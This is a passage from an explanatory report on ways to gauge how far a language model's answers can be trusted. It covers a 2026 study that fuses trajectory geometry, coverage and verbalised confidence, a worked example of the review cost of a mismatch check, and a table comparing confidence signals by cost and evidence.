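In a study from May 2026, a fused score beat agreement with half as many samples. Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories*, combine three signals:

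- **Geometry.** The model reasons about a multiple-choice question without seeing the options. A program cuts the trace into overlapping windows of 30 words, and an embedding model turns each window and each option into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Confidence is high if the trace ends up much closer to one option than to the others.
- **Coverage.** Another model proposes possible answers, and a model judge decides whether the right answer is among them.
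- **Verbalised confidence.** The model rereads its own reasoning and rates its answer from 0 to 100.

The geometric score depends on Dⱼ, the distance between the trace and option j, averaged over four traces:

Confidence = exp(β D_chosen) / Σⱼ exp(β Dⱼ)

The researchers fit β on questions with known answers. It comes out negative, so a shorter distance means more confidence. They measure the distance from the next-to-last window, because the last one may simply restate the answer. On GPQA Diamond, β became positive when they used the last window, so the score would have wrongly treated a longer distance as a sign of more confidence.

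The tests covered Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on three benchmarks. The fused score with four samples beat agreement among eight samples in all six settings, with a median AUROC of 0.78 against 0.71. In four of the six, the gain was clearly larger than chance would explain. The fused system cost 51% less than ten samples, and would cost about 39% less than eight if cost rises in proportion to the number of samples.

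Coverage makes this result hard to use in practice, because the judge compares the proposed answers with the answer key, which nobody has for a new question. In a wider test with 18 settings, the median AUC was 0.78 with all three signals and 0.69 without coverage.

Once β is set, geometry does not need the answer key. When Boubnovski Martell and colleagues used it to score the majority-vote answer, it beat the size of the majority by a median of 0.060. The advantage depends partly on the embedding model. With a different one, geometry at four samples beat agreement at eight by a median of only 0.027.

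The study also isolates questions for which no sampled trace reached the right answer. On these, resampling has little chance of exposing the error. The table shows how well each signal separated such errors from right answers across the six settings:

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.48–0.61 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.60–0.77 |
| Geometry | 0.61–0.88 |

Stated confidence beats agreement here, the reverse of the result for Apple's model. One likely reason is that Apple's model gave nearly every answer the same confidence, while the ratings from Gemini and Claude varied enough to be informative. The comparison also favors stated confidence because it uses errors that repeated sampling missed. Stated confidence would do worse on errors that the models had rated with high confidence.

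### Adding a mismatch check to the 1,000 answers

In the worked example from the first section, a model gave 800 high-confidence answers, of which 80 were wrong. Reviewing the 200 low-confidence answers found 120 errors and none of those 80. Suppose a mismatch check now runs on the 800 and wrongly flags 72 of the 720 right answers, or 10%. Its value depends on how many of the 80 errors it finds:

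| | No check | Finds 40 of 80 | Finds 8 of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra reviews | 0 | 112 | 80 |
| Precision of the flags | – | 36% | 10% |
| Answers accepted | 800 | 688 | 720 |
| Errors among them | 80 | 40 | 72 |
| Error rate among accepted answers | 10% | 5.8% | 10% |
| AUROC within the 800 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

In the better case, the reviewer does 312 reviews and finds 160 of the 200 errors. Finding an error takes an average of 2.8 reviews in the high-confidence group, compared with 1.7 in the low-confidence group, so the check is worth using if missing an error is worse than doing about three reviews.

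In the worse case, the check flags a tenth of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones, which is no better than picking 80 answers at random. This is hard to spot from the number of flags, since 80 is not very different from 112. The reviewer has to count how many flagged answers are actually wrong, and also review a sample of the unflagged answers to estimate how many errors the check misses. A small trial gives only a rough estimate of how well the check works. If the trial contains ten confident errors and the check finds five, the true share of confident errors it catches could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 76%.

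A second check helps only if it finds different errors. Suppose it also catches half the errors and wrongly flags 10% of right answers. If its results are independent of the first check's, it finds 20 of the remaining 40 errors with 85 more reviews, and the error rate falls to 3.3%. If it catches exactly the errors the first one caught, the reviewer does about 65 more reviews and finds no more errors. Mehta's results for stated confidence resemble the second case. So do Althoubi's results for a combination of six signals, which was barely better than agreement alone.

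### The signals side by side

The AUROCs in this table cover all answers unless otherwise noted, and they come from different tasks. The resources listed are those needed beyond producing one answer.

| Signal | Input | Extra cost | Errors it can reveal | Errors it misses | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalised confidence | The model's own rating | A few words or one short call | Those with a lower rating | Those rated as high as right answers | Many studies; AUROC from 0.46 to 0.96 |
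| Certainty markers | Wording of the answer or trace | Almost none | Those with visible hedging | Those in assured wording | Several studies; mostly 0.54–0.65 |
| Length | Length of the response | None | Some on hard reasoning problems | Most on factual questions | Few studies; 0.51 and 0.68 in the Apple audit |
| Token probabilities | Probabilities from the model | None | Those where another answer was almost as likely | Those the model finds highly probable | Several studies; 0.46–0.90 |
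| Hidden-state probe | Activations and labelled examples | Little after training | Some given with high stated confidence | Many that differ from right attempts at the same problem | Several studies; mostly 0.69–0.96 |
| Reasoning–action mismatch | Reasoning and recommendation | One call or one human reader | Actions that the reasoning does not support | Actions that follow from wrong reasoning | Thin; 0.74 on 44 coding runs, untested among confident answers |
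| Causal coherence | Cause-and-effect claims | One call to extract them, one per link tested | Wrong order, broken chains, conflicting signs | Coherent accounts of the wrong cause | Mostly single examples; no AUROC for errors |
| Reasoning graphs | One or more traces | Extraction, and up to 19 more traces | Some with unusual or scattered reasoning | Flaws that all traces share | Weak; 65–71% of predictions right from the shape of a trace |
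| Intervention tests | Edited versions of the question | One run per edit, plus repeats | Those caused by an influence the explanation omits | Those with faithful reasoning | Weak for finding errors; one study found the reverse of the expected pattern |
| Agreement | Five to ten answers | Four to nine more answers | Those that change between samples | Self-consistent errors | Strong overall; often 0.56–0.89, but near chance on repeated errors |
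| Structural uncertainty | Five solutions and the model's preferences | Four more solutions and 20 comparisons | Some unanimous errors in maths | Most on retrieval tasks | One study, at unequal cost |
| Trajectory geometry | Traces and candidate answers | Three more traces and embeddings | Some that resampling misses | Those where the trace settles firmly on a wrong option | One study; 0.61–0.88 on errors that no sample avoided |
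| Model judge | The output and, ideally, the source data | One call per judge | Those that the source data contradict | Those that the judge shares | Good on planted errors when the judge sees the data; adding the agent's reasoning did not help |
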